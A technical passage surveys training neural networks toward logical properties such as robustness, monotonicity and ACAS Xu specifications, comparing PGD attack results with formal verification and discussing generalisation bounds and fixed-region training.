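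A third kind of constraint covered the line segment between two nearby samples with different labels and required the output probabilities to change evenly along it. This constraint was much harder to learn. Constraint satisfaction rose from 17.58% to 42.19% on MNIST and from 21.24% to 53.16% on Fashion-MNIST.

Fischer and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly 2 times as long with constraints on samples and 10 times as long with constraints on balls. In their own timings, the factor ranged from 1.6 to 2.5 for samples and from 2.3 to 61 for balls and segments. The highest value came from robustness training on MNIST with 50 PGD steps, where an epoch, one pass through the training data, took 866 seconds instead of 14. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so a more thorough search takes longer.

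### Proofs for small networks

In the Fashion-MNIST test from the first section, Casadio and colleagues used the verifier Marabou, which either proves a property for the whole ball or finds a counterexample, if it finishes in time. To keep this feasible they used networks with only 30 hidden units, whose scores could range from −100 to 100. Besides the network with an ordinary loss, they trained three with different constraints and tested them in the same way, with a radius of 0.1 per pixel. These are the proved shares of the 200 Fashion-MNIST images:

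| Training constraint | Label stays correct | Scores move by at most 10 | Local Lipschitz property, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Score of the true label at least 0.52 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Scores move by at most 10 | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Local Lipschitz property, L = 10 | 34.0% | 100% | 0% |

Marabou proved that the Lipschitz-trained network met the output-distance requirement around every test image, but it did not prove the Lipschitz property around any of them. The results for traffic signs were similar, at 97% for output distance and 0% for the Lipschitz property. Casadio and colleagues conclude that it helps to train for a stronger property than the one to be proved.

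The two properties differ more than they appear to in the table. With L = 10 and a radius of 0.1, the Lipschitz property would limit the change in the scores to 1, while the proved requirement allows a change of 10. A change of 10 can easily alter the label, and only 34% of the Fashion-MNIST images had a provably stable label. The 0% does not necessarily mean that Marabou found a counterexample for every image. Casadio and colleagues say that Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible for verifiers of this kind.

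A threshold of 0.52 guarantees the right label if the outputs are probabilities, but these networks output raw scores between −100 and 100, so another label can still score higher when the true label scores 0.52. This may explain the second network's poor result.

### Attacks that miss most counterexamples

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan measured the gap between attack and proof directly. They trained a small convolutional network, a type suited to images, on MNIST so that the raw score of the true label would stay at 3 or above within 0.4 of each image. PGD then found no violation around any test image, whether the network had trained with DL2 or with a fuzzy logic. Marabou checked 500 of the test images at several radii, with 30 seconds for each:

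| Radius | No logical loss | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 of 391 proved | 495 of 496 | 498 of 499 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 444 | 384 of 413 | 368 of 397 |
| 0.3 | 0 of 500 | 183 of 331 | 157 of 301 |
| 0.4 | 0 of 500 | 73 of 356 | 27 of 293 |

The second number in each cell is the number of images that Marabou settled in time. At the training radius of 0.4, it proved the property for 73 images of the DL2 network and refuted it for 283, more than half of the 500, although the attack score was 100%. Even if the property held for all 144 undecided images, it would hold for only 43% of the total. At 0.1, a quarter of the training radius, Marabou proved almost every case, so training had a substantial effect, but over a much smaller region than the attack results indicated.

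Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan also point out that a network can easily satisfy this property in an unhelpful way, by keeping every label's score above 3. The network trained without a logical loss already passed the attack on 79.68% of the images. A better constraint would compare the true label's score with those of the other labels, but it would need more queries per image.

### Satisfying an implication through its premise

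An implication holds whenever its premise is false, so DL2 translates "if a then b" as "not a, or b". Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by making a false instead of making b true. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with rules such as "if the probability of cat is at least 0.1, dog must be at least as probable as frog". With Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic, rule satisfaction under attack rose from 36.96% to 97.07%, but accuracy fell from 62.83% to 18.66%. The network had learned to keep the probability of "cat" low even for pictures of cats.

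DL2 didn't have this problem here. Its accuracy was 65.54%, slightly above the network without the constraint, but it reached only 61.69% under attack. On MNIST, the same shortcut appeared without visible loss of accuracy. A constraint with one rule for even digits and one for odd digits reached more than 99% satisfaction under attack with four of the fuzzy logics, but the premise of the second rule was always false in all those networks. A high satisfaction figure for an implication is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often its premise holds.

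### Digits and a gliding drone

In their 2025 framework paper, Flinkow and colleagues returned to output-distance robustness on MNIST, requiring that no output change by more than 0.05 within a distance of 0.3 from each image.

| Measure | No logical loss | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
| Satisfied on random samples | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
| Satisfied under attack | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

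Random sampling reveals little about violations near the data points. A network trained without a logical loss satisfied the property at 86% of random inputs, yet PGD found a violation around almost every image. Training with DL2 removed most of the violations that PGD could find and lowered accuracy by 2.34 percentage points. Fuzzy logic did no better under attack and lowered accuracy by 13 points. Flinkow and colleagues did not verify these networks, so the 92% satisfaction rate is an upper estimate.

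Their second case is a controller for a gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should descend along the line y = −x. The network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units. It receives two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the horizontal and vertical positions. Its output is the position of the centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. Flinkow and colleagues trained separate networks for four properties:

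1. Far above the line, the output is at least 0.187, which makes the drone pitch down.
2. Close to the line and at a suitable pitch angle, the output lies between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. Just above the line, when the drone is moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187, which makes it pitch up.
4. Close to the line, the output differs from the output at the data point by at most 0.3 times the distance between the inputs.

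The controller trained without a logical loss had a root-mean-square error of 0.00036, or 3.0% of the output range. This error measures the typical size of the controller's deviation from the desired output. The table gives the other networks' errors on the same scale. For property 2, the fuzzy column shows the result for the best of four fuzzy logics.

| Property | Under attack, no logical loss | Under attack, DL2 | Under attack, fuzzy | Error, DL2 | Error, fuzzy |
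|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pitch down | 34.38% | 98.44% | 98.44% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 2. Intermediate output | 0% | 95.31% | 85.94% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| 3. Pitch up | 0% | 95.31% | 92.19% | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 4. Local Lipschitz property | 0% | 71.88% | 93.75% | 15.4% | 18.0% |

Every constraint made the controller less accurate. The Lipschitz property had the largest effect, raising the error five- to sixfold. All networks trained with a logical loss satisfied their property on 100% of random samples, so only the attack revealed the remaining failures. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test set of 64 samples. If so, the gap between 95.31% and 92.19% for property 3 is two samples.

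The regions also match the wording of the properties only roughly. "Close to the line" should compare the drone's height with its own horizontal position, but a box can only have constant limits. Flinkow and colleagues therefore compare the height with the horizontal position of the data point x₀ and leave the horizontal position of x free, so the box around a data point also contains inputs far from the line. As printed, property 3 applies to no inputs, because it defines "moving fast" as a velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, while the stated range for that input is 0.97 to 3.49. The network trained without a logical loss failed the property on every random sample, so the experiment must have used some other region.

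### Losses that keep a slope after success

The most direct successor, by Flinkow and colleagues in 2026, deals with the flat stretches that defeated PGD in the one-dimensional example. DL2 and the fuzzy logics stop distinguishing between inputs once the formula holds, so the search gets no hint of where a violation might be. The new logic, Quantitative Linear Logic or QLL, translates "t ≤ t′" as t − t′ without cutting it off at 0. The loss becomes negative when the formula holds and keeps falling as the margin grows. For "and", QLL uses a smooth approximation of the larger of two losses:

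V(φ and ψ) = (1/p) · log(e^(p·V(φ)) + e^(p·V(ψ)))

A larger p brings the result closer to the true maximum. For any finite p, both parts still influence the gradient, and the more violated part has more weight.

Flinkow and colleagues trained networks to predict the correct label within 0.2 of each MNIST image, then attacked and verified them at the same radius. The figures are averages over five training runs, and "undecided" means Marabou gave no answer within 30 seconds.

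| Logic | Accuracy | Under attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

Gödel has the highest attack result of the three logics, yet Marabou refuted the property on more than 99% of the images it checked for Gödel. QLL has the lowest attack result and by far the highest proved share. The attack results are not comparable with each other, because the strength of an attack depends on the loss that guides it, and each network apparently faced an attack built from its own logic. The proved shares are comparable, but they varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for QLL and 22 for DL2.

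A simpler experiment isolates the effect of the cut-off at 0. The property required a minimum score for the true label everywhere within 0.1 of each image. This is a single comparison with no "and" or "or", so QLL differs from DL2 only in letting the loss become negative. All the networks trained with either logic passed the attack on every image, but Marabou proved the property in 93.4% of cases for QLL and 24.2% for DL2.

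The gain was smaller on a harder task, in which a network had to identify the visible faces of a die and never report two opposite faces together. QLL raised the share of images with a proof from 6.2% to 14.7%. Using DL2 instead lowered it to 3.2%, even though the DL2 networks withstood the attack on 90% of the images.

Flinkow and colleagues used the same formula for training and verification, and ran Marabou through a specification language called Vehicle. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) presents Vehicle as a way to write a specification once, train and verify a network with it, and export it to a theorem prover for proofs about the surrounding system. Verification remains essential with QLL too, because Flinkow and colleagues have no proven bound that links the final loss to satisfaction of the original formula.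 They also describe their experiments as purely demonstrative, given the size of the networks and datasets.

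## Whether properties learned near training points hold on unseen inputs

Once in use, a network receives inputs other than its training points. These unseen inputs fall into three groups:

- New samples from the same distribution as the training data, each with its own ball. For a digit reader, these are digits that similar people wrote and the same kind of scanner recorded.
- Inputs in the gaps between the balls around the training points, whether or not anyone would ever produce them.
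- Samples from another distribution, such as digits from a different scanner or network traffic recorded a year later.

The groups overlap, because a new sample may itself lie in a gap, but each calls for a different kind of evidence.

A test-set score measures only how the network does on new samples from the same distribution. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so the test points come from the same source as the training points. Fischer and colleagues and Flinkow and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, report scores of this kind. If a property holds in the neighborhoods of 90% of test points, it probably holds in the neighborhoods of about 90% of future samples from that source. The score doesn't guarantee that the property holds for any particular input in the gaps between data points, or for data from another source.

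### New samples from the same source

Suppose a verifier checks a local property around n test points that played no part in training. Let p be the probability that the ball around a new sample contains a counterexample. If the verifier proves the property around all n points, then with confidence 1 − δ

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

If p were larger than this, the chance of n successes in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, would be below δ. With 10,000 test points and δ = 0.05, p is at most 0.0003. If the property fails around a share q of the test points, the corresponding bound is

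p ≤ q + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The square root is about 0.012 for 10,000 points and 0.15 for 64, which appears to be the size of the gliding drone's test set. These bounds hold for any network and any distribution, as long as the test points are drawn independently from that distribution. If the check uses PGD, p is only the probability that PGD finds a counterexample.

The same calculation doesn't work on the training set, because training chose the network for its low violations there. Learning theory deals with this by requiring a bound that holds at once for every network that training could have chosen. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), Chamon and Ribeiro extend this approach to learning with constraints. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) gives a definition with two distributions, D₀ for the prediction task and D for the constraint. A class of networks is learnable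 under constraints if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every such pair of distributions, some learning rule returns a suitable network with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough samples from both. The network has to be

- nearly optimal, meaning that its expected loss under D₀ is within ε of the best loss possible under the constraint, and
- nearly feasible, meaning that its expected constraint loss under D exceeds the permitted limit by at most ε.

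Here ε is a tolerance, not the radius of a ball. A local property fits the definition if we define the constraint loss at a sample x₀ as the worst violation in the ball around x₀. For a requirement on individual inputs, the natural counterpart of near-feasibility is that the requirement fails only on a set of inputs with probability at most ε. Both versions allow some violations.

Chamon and Ribeiro prove that learning with constraints is possible exactly when learning without them is. Their proof uses a simple rule: among the networks that satisfy the constraint on the training samples, choose the one with the lowest training loss. Because that problem is hard to solve directly, they also analyse a version with an adjustable weight μ:

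max over μ ≥ 0 of min over θ of [ average loss + μ · (average violation − c) ]

Here c is the permitted average violation. The weight μ replaces the fixed balance λ from the previous section, and it rises while the violation exceeds c and falls while it is below c. The error of this method depends on how rich the family of networks is and how difficult the constraint is to meet.

This theory makes several assumptions that need not hold in ordinary practice. The samples must be independent and come from the distribution the network will be used on. The constraint loss must be the true worst violation in each ball, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it. The inner minimisation over θ must succeed, which gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee.

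The number of samples also has to be large relative to the variety of possible networks, and a crude version of the bound shows how large. If training chooses among M networks and the chosen one satisfies the property around all n training points, then with confidence 1 − δ

p ≤ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n

A network with 44,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^1,408,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 976,000. Guaranteeing p ≤ 0.01 would take about 98 million training samples. With 60,000 samples, the bound on p is about 16, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1. Sharper measures of variety can give better bounds, but learnability in principle doesn't determine what happens with a dataset of ordinary size.

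### When robustness on new samples declines

Experiments, mostly on adversarial training, show that robustness can differ widely between training and test points. In adversarial training, the network learns from the worst inputs that PGD finds in the balls around training points. Robust accuracy is the share of points that the network labels correctly under such an attack. In 2020, Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training set as training continues but peaks and then falls on the test set.

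*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows the effect on CIFAR-10 at radii from 2/255 to 8/255. It is mild at the smallest radius and more severe at larger ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a run at a radius of 8/255 in which robust test accuracy jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, and then declined over the following epochs.

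This decline can be missed if only ordinary accuracy is measured. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares each network at its most robust stage with the same network at the end of training. The final network still correctly labelled unaltered test images that had lost their robustness in between, but its accuracy on those images under attack fell steeply as the radius grew and was near zero at the full radius. The paper attributes this to the network memorising noise in the training images, which bends the decision boundary towards some of the test images.

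A faster optimiser does not solve the problem of overfitting. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested Muon, a recent alternative to standard gradient descent, on CIFAR-10 against several kinds of perturbation together. After 10 to 15 epochs, Muon reached robust accuracy of about 40–44%, compared with 25–35% for standard stochastic gradient descent, but several Muon runs still overfitted later. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports more success with BETA, a training method that uses different objectives for the attacker and the network. The network from BETA's last epoch was about as robust as the one from its best epoch. However, when every method was compared at its best epoch, BETA performed much like the others.

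The Muon paper recommends stopping training early and choosing the network with the highest robust accuracy on separate validation data. The bounds above suggest why this works. Choosing among 200 saved versions of a network adds only ln 200, or 5.3, to the ln(1/δ) inside the square root. With 1,000 validation images, this increases the margin from 3.9 to 6.4 percentage points, whereas the bound for all possible parameter settings was useless even with 60,000 images.

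### The gaps between samples

Finitely many samples can guarantee a property throughout the domain if they lie densely enough and the network changes slowly enough. Let g(x) be a score that must never be negative, such as the distance between a controller's output and its permitted limit. Suppose that

- g is at least m at each of the points x₁, …, x_N,
- every input in the domain lies within distance r of at least one of these points, and
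- g has Lipschitz constant K over the whole domain.

Take any input x and the nearest point xᵢ. Then

g(x) ≥ g(xᵢ) − K‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ m − Kr

The requirement therefore holds everywhere if r is at most m/K.

The difficulty is that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the input dimension d. With m = 0.1 and K = 1, r can be at most 0.1. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, each point covers a cube with sides of 0.2. Five cubes fit along each side of the domain [0, 1]^d, so 5^d points are enough: 25 for d = 2, about 10 million for d = 10, and about 10⁵⁴⁸ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. No arrangement can use fewer, because each cube has a volume of 0.2^d and together they must fill a volume of 1. Doubling K raises the count to 10^d.

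With 60,000 points, the size of the MNIST training set, the cubes can cover the domain only if 60,000 · (2r)⁷⁸⁴ is at least 1, so r must be at least 0.493. A single uniformly grey image already covers the domain with r = 0.5, so 60,000 ideally placed images would hardly improve on one.

The training images give a weaker guarantee than the grey one. Their corner pixels are always black, so an image with one white corner pixel is at distance 1 from all of them, which reduces the guarantee to m − K.

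The argument also needs K, a Lipschitz constant over the whole domain, which is itself a global property. The samples do not determine K, as the first section showed with a function that is flat on two balls and steep between them. A covering argument can therefore extend local checks to the whole domain only when another global property is already known.

The MNIST balls from the first section fill at most about 10⁻¹⁶⁹ of the pixel box, so they leave almost all of it uncovered. The usual reply is that real images also occupy a tiny part of the box, so most of the uncovered volume doesn't matter.

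That reply is right about volume, but volume helps only if new real images fall inside the balls, and new digits rarely will. Moving a pen stroke one pixel to the side turns some pixels from white to nearly black, a distance close to 1 and about three times the radius. The proof for the old ball doesn't extend that far, so any robustness around the redrawn digit comes from training having generalised. The share of realistic new inputs that fall inside the regions is therefore a better measure than volume.

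### Sentences inside and outside the regions

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, measured this share for sentences. They wanted filters that recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human or asks it for medical advice. An existing language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a small network with 30 inputs classified the embedding. The training data contained 3,400 questions about identity and 989 medical queries.

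They built several kinds of region around these known sentences. Some were cubes of a fixed radius. Others were boxes around a sentence and a handful of rewritten versions of it, made by deleting, repeating or reordering words, or by rephrasing the whole sentence with a program called Polyjuice. They rotated the boxes to fit the data more tightly. They also tried one large box for all the sentences of a kind, which they shrank until it contained no training sentences of any other kind.

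To estimate coverage, they then generated 144,500 rewritten identity questions and 11,209 rewritten medical queries and counted how many fell inside the regions. The table gives these counts and the share of regions that the verifier ERAN could prove for a network with ordinary training.

| Regions | Identity: rewrites inside | Identity: regions proved | Medical: rewrites inside | Medical: regions proved |
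|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes of radius 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Cubes of radius 0.05 | 38.47% | 0% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Boxes around rewritten sentences | 47.67% | 1.80% | 28.74% | 50.09% |
| One large box | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% | 0% |

The smallest cubes have a high verification score but contain only 10 of the 11,209 rewritten medical queries. Larger cubes contain many more sentences but are much harder to verify. The boxes around rewritten sentences, whose shape follows the way sentences vary, improve on cubes of radius 0.05, even though the identity boxes have about the same average volume as those cubes.

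These results support the reply about volume. The boxes for identity questions fill only about 6 parts in 10²³ of the smallest box around the training data, yet they contain 47.67% of the rewritten questions. However, Casadio and colleagues describe this figure as the share of sentences inside verified boxes, when it covers all 3,400 boxes, and Marabou, the stronger verifier, proved only 11.69% of the boxes.

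In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only verified regions. They added rewrites from the chatbot Vicuna, discarded those whose embeddings were too far from that of the original sentence, and trained the network with PGD inside the resulting boxes. Marabou then verified 21.89% of the identity boxes and 73.47% of the medical ones. The verified boxes contained 21.65% of the rewritten identity questions and 70.6% of the rewritten medical queries.

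The figures within each pair nearly match because most of the sentences counted were also used to build the boxes. The totals, 44,013 and 15,530 sentences, equal the numbers of rewrites generated for that purpose, and 87% and 96% of these survived the filter. A box always contains the sentences that define it, so the paired figures mainly reflect how many boxes Marabou could verify. They provide little evidence about sentences that were not used to build the boxes.

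Rewritten test sentences are better evidence, because neither the boxes nor the training included them. A network with ordinary training recognised 71.86% of rewritten identity questions (its recall). Training with PGD inside the boxes, before any filtering, raised recall to 94.66%. Recall on medical queries rose from 89.64% to 95.17%.

Training around known sentences carried over to rewrites of new ones, but it also caused more false alarms. The share of flagged messages that were identity questions fell from 94.77% to 81.25%. One likely reason is that the boxes surrounded only the sentences to be flagged, which pushes the network towards flagging more messages.

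A proof for a whole box also assumes that every sentence in it should have the same label. Two people checked a sample of the rewrites and judged the label wrong for 20% and 24% of the identity questions that Vicuna had rephrased. Casadio and colleagues found few such errors inside verified boxes, in at most 3 boxes out of 3,400. One example was "You a liar", a rewrite of "Are you a liar", which the dataset does not count as a question about identity.

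### Where a monotonicity penalty has an effect

Training for monotonicity raises the same problem of where to place the points. A common method computes the slope of the output with respect to the chosen input xᵢ and adds a penalty wherever the slope is negative:

penalty = average over the chosen points of max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)

In *Monotonicity Regularization* (2022), Monteiro and colleagues compared applying a monotonicity penalty at training points, at random points and at mixtures of the two. The choice of points determined where in the domain the network became monotonic. Earlier methods had produced networks that were monotonic only in a small part of the domain, so they recommend mixtures, which apply the penalty over a much larger region.

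Neither training points nor random points are enough by themselves. Penalties at training points don't directly constrain the network in the gaps between them. Random points land in the gaps but almost never near the data. In the box [0, 1]^d, a uniformly random point lies within 0.3 of a given data point with probability at most 0.6^d, which is 0.6% for ten inputs and about 1 in 27,000 for twenty.

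The same problem affects constrained-learning theory if the constraint's distribution D is uniform over the pixel box. A network could then violate the constraint throughout the balls around all 60,000 MNIST images and still satisfy it on an input drawn from D with probability at least about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶⁹.

Mixtures avoid this. Let x be a data point, u a random point and t a number between 0 and 1. The mixture (1 − t)x + tu lies at distance t‖u − x‖ from x, which is at most t. If t is uniformly random, at least 30% of the mixtures are within 0.3 of the data point, however many inputs there are, while the others lie further into the gaps. Mixtures are still a finite sample, so they make training more likely to correct a violation but don't guarantee that none remains.

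Even for a function of one input, a penalty at finitely many points may not guarantee a property over the whole domain. *GC-ART* (2026) trains a curve that adjusts the brightness of an image before classification. Training penalises every fall in the curve between neighbouring points on a grid of 32 values from 0 to 1. The paper notes that this discourages falls on the grid but doesn't guarantee that the curve is monotonic.

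Suppose the penalty reaches 0 and the curve has Lipschitz constant K. The grid points are h = 1/31 apart. Between two neighbouring points, the curve can rise at most Kh/2 above the higher of its values at those points and fall at most Kh/2 below the lower. The output can therefore fall by at most Kh, or K/31, from any input to any larger one. The curve is almost monotonic if K is small, but the argument again depends on a global slope bound. An equally fine grid over five inputs would have more than 33 million points.

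Checking the slope at individual points is weaker than comparing outputs across a grid. The slope of a ReLU network can change abruptly between linear pieces, so a positive slope at a sample does not guarantee a positive slope outside the piece that contains it, even if the network has a small Lipschitz constant.

Some recent methods still apply the penalty only to training data. In *DIM*, Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025) fit a straight line to the predictions in each training batch for each input that should be monotonic, and sort the batch by prediction. They then add a penalty wherever the prediction rises by less than the line does between one observation and the next. They report better predictions on ride-hailing trips in Chicago and on synthetic data.

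Better predictions do not show that the network is monotonic. The penalty is not a reliable measure of monotonicity either, because it compares observations whose other inputs also differ. As printed, it equals 0 for a network with a single input whose output falls in a straight line as that input rises, because the fitted line falls at the same rate. It also penalizes a network whose output always rises, but along a curve.

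### Data from another source

A bound for one distribution extends to another only if the two are similar. If every set of inputs is at most w times as likely under the new source as under the old one, the probability of a violation is at most w times its old value. With an old bound of p = 0.0003 and w = 100, the new bound is 3%. If the new source produces inputs that the old one never did, no finite w exists, and the test score doesn't measure whether the property holds on those inputs.

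*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) trained models that match images with text on attacked images from one set of classes, then tested them on both those classes and new ones. Averaged over 11 datasets, the models withstood a PGD attack of radius 4/255 on 27.48% of test images from the training classes and 15.65% of those from the new classes. An attack designed specifically against this method lowered the figures to 23.62% and 13.66%. Some of the gap between the training classes and the new ones may be because the new classes were harder to recognise.

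In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (2025), Flood, Casadio and colleagues tested whether a proved local property helps on data from another source. Their networks classify a connection between two computers as harmless or malicious, using the sizes, timing, direction and flags of its first packets. They trained the networks on a public collection of traffic from 2017. One test set came from a similar collection from 2018, and for the other they generated attacks at different connection speeds and with different page sizes.

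They compared ordinary training with training towards hand-written specifications, which are fixed-region properties. One requires the network to report an attack whenever a connection opens correctly but its packets then arrive with unusual delays. During training, they used PGD to search these regions for counterexamples, which they added to the training data.

| Detector of denial-of-service attacks | 2018 collection | Generated attacks |
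|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5583 | 0.5622 |
| LUCID, a more complex existing detector | 0.5421 | 0.5468 |
| Training towards specifications | 0.9111 | 0.9521 |

Flood and colleagues call these figures F1 scores in one place and accuracy in another. Half of the test connections were malicious, so random guessing would score about 0.5 on either measure. The first two detectors were therefore barely useful on traffic from another source.

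Flood and colleagues also trained a network with PGD in balls of radius 0.1 around the data points and verified that it was locally robust around each one. It scored only 0.5792 on the test data, hardly better than the network with ordinary training. Their explanation is that small arbitrary changes to a connection don't resemble the ways real traffic varies, so the network learns little from them about traffic from elsewhere.

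The specifications also helped with other kinds of attack. Using the 2018 data, a network trained only on denial-of-service attacks and the matching specifications scored 0.8871 on attempts to guess passwords for the remote-login protocol SSH, compared with 0.4456 without the specifications. Flood and colleagues attribute this to the fact that connections between the same two computers follow each other quickly in both kinds of attack.

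The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fixed regions instead of balls, because the specifications also contain expert knowledge about attacks that the locally robust network never received. Some specifications needed more than 40 rounds of correction after the verifier produced unrealistic counterexamples. Errors can still remain in them. The printed specification for one type of attack traffic requires the label "benign", presumably a misprint.

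The specifications also cover the two classes unevenly. The verified rules for denial-of-service attacks apply to 82.83% of the malicious connections in the test data. The rules for benign traffic apply to only 2.22% of the benign connections, so no rule prevents a false alarm on the rest.

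## Training over a fixed input region instead of around data points

Engineers often know how a network should behave in a class of situations, whether or not the training set contains any of them. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the standard example. They compress a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes into less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, describes 45 of these networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU units and five output scores, the lowest of which marks the best advisory.

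### From a sentence to a box

Property 2 of ACAS Xu, the example from the first section, concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the advised aircraft. It restricts three of the five inputs and leaves the other two their full range:

| Input | Whole domain | Property 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | 55,947.691 to 60,760 |
| Direction of the intruder (radians) | −π to π | −π to π |
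| Heading of the intruder (radians) | −π to π | −π to π |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 |

This box fills about one five-thousandth of the domain. The intruder's speed of 60 feet per second is an upper bound. Flinkow and colleagues, who use property 2 to illustrate their 2025 framework, mistakenly list it as a lower bound, so their printed box covers intruders flying at 60 to 1,200 feet per second instead of 60 or less.

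The translation turns "and" into an intersection of regions, "or" into a union and "not" into a complement. The intersection of two overlapping boxes is always a box, but their union usually isn't. For example, Property 6 of ACAS Xu covers intruders at an angle between 0.7 and π or between −π and −0.7, so training has to search two boxes.

To keep "clear of conflict" from being the worst option, its score must be lower than at least one of the scores for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right:

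y_COC < y_WL or y_COC < y_WR or y_COC < y_SL or y_COC < y_SR

Leaving ties aside, DL2 turns this into a product of four terms:

V = max(y_COC − y_WL, 0) · max(y_COC − y_WR, 0) · max(y_COC − y_SL, 0) · max(y_COC − y_SR, 0)

Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 more than the other four. Then V is 0.0024. The slope of V with respect to each gap is the product of the other three gaps, so it is 0.024 for the smallest gap and 0.006 for the largest. Gradient descent therefore mainly reduces the smallest gap, and closing that gap is enough to make V zero.

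A precisely stated property can still be the wrong requirement. *Reluplex* checked property 2 on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was not "clear of conflict", and it held on one and failed on 35. The designers later judged the failures acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Training the networks to satisfy property 2 would have removed behaviour that the designers accepted.

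### How the objective changes

In the objective for local properties, each data point x₀ has its own ball and its own worst violation. With a fixed box H(l, u), the worst violation is the same for every data point, so it moves outside the average:

min over θ of [ λ · average loss over D + (1 − λ) · max over x ∈ H(l, u) of V(x) ]

The data now affects only the first term. If the search were reliable, one search of the box per training step would be enough. Flinkow and colleagues' code attaches a box to every data point, so with a fixed region it searches the same box once per sample in the batch, from different starting points.

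The new objective also gives a violation more weight. When only one ball out of 60,000 contains a violation, the local objective divides it by 60,000, while a violation anywhere in the fixed box counts in full. But the box may contain no training data. The prediction loss then does not directly constrain the network's outputs there, and a property such as "not the worst advice" leaves most of the decision undetermined.

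Flinkow and colleagues did not train an ACAS Xu network, because the ACAS Xu training data isn't public. Their drone experiments used boxes that depend on a data point, so those experiments don't test the fixed-region objective.

### Conditions that link two inputs

The gliding drone's condition "close to the line y = −x" links two inputs, so a box cannot describe it exactly. Suppose both coordinates range from −1 to 1 and "close" means |x + y| ≤ 0.1. The points that meet the condition form a diagonal strip covering about 10% of the square, but the smallest box containing the strip is the whole square. Training on that box would impose the requirement on about nine times as much area outside the strip as inside it.

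One remedy is to keep the large box and make the condition the premise of an implication. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, rewrite such implications with "or", as DL2 does, and check them over the surrounding box. For the strip, this becomes

for all x, y in the square: |x + y| > 0.1 or Q

Training cannot satisfy the property here by making the premise false, because the network's weights don't affect whether a point lies in the strip. The premise does make the search harder. With DL2, the violation is 0 on the 90% of the square outside the strip, so a PGD search that starts there has no gradient to follow.

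### Random points across the region

The simplest way to cover a region is to sample it afresh at every training step. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, do this for monotonicity, with the whole input domain as the region. At each step they draw 1,024 uniformly random points and add λ times a squared version of the previous section's slope penalty,

R = average over the points of Σ max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)²

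where the sum runs over the inputs that should be monotonic, and λ now multiplies the penalty alone. After training, a verifier looks for the lowest slope anywhere in the domain. If it can prove that this slope is at least 0, the network is monotonic. Otherwise they multiply λ by 10, starting from 1, and train again.

The verifier can do this because the slope of a ReLU network depends only on which units are active. For a network with one hidden layer, the slope in input i is

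∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ aⱼ wⱼᵢ zⱼ

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, aⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output, and zⱼ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. A solver looks for the combination of zⱼ with the lowest slope, among those that some input in the domain can produce. It can stop early once it has a lower bound of at least 0. With 100 hidden units this took less than four seconds, but exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 units. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues verify two layers at a time. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a network can be monotonic even if some of its parts are not, so they also penalise each pair of layers during training.

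Liu and colleagues found that the plain penalty always left the lowest slope slightly below 0. They report replacing max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ) with max(b, −∂f/∂xᵢ) for a small positive b. As printed, this would make the problem worse, because slopes of −b and 0 would receive the same penalty. A penalty of max(0, b − ∂f/∂xᵢ)² would push slopes above b, as intended.

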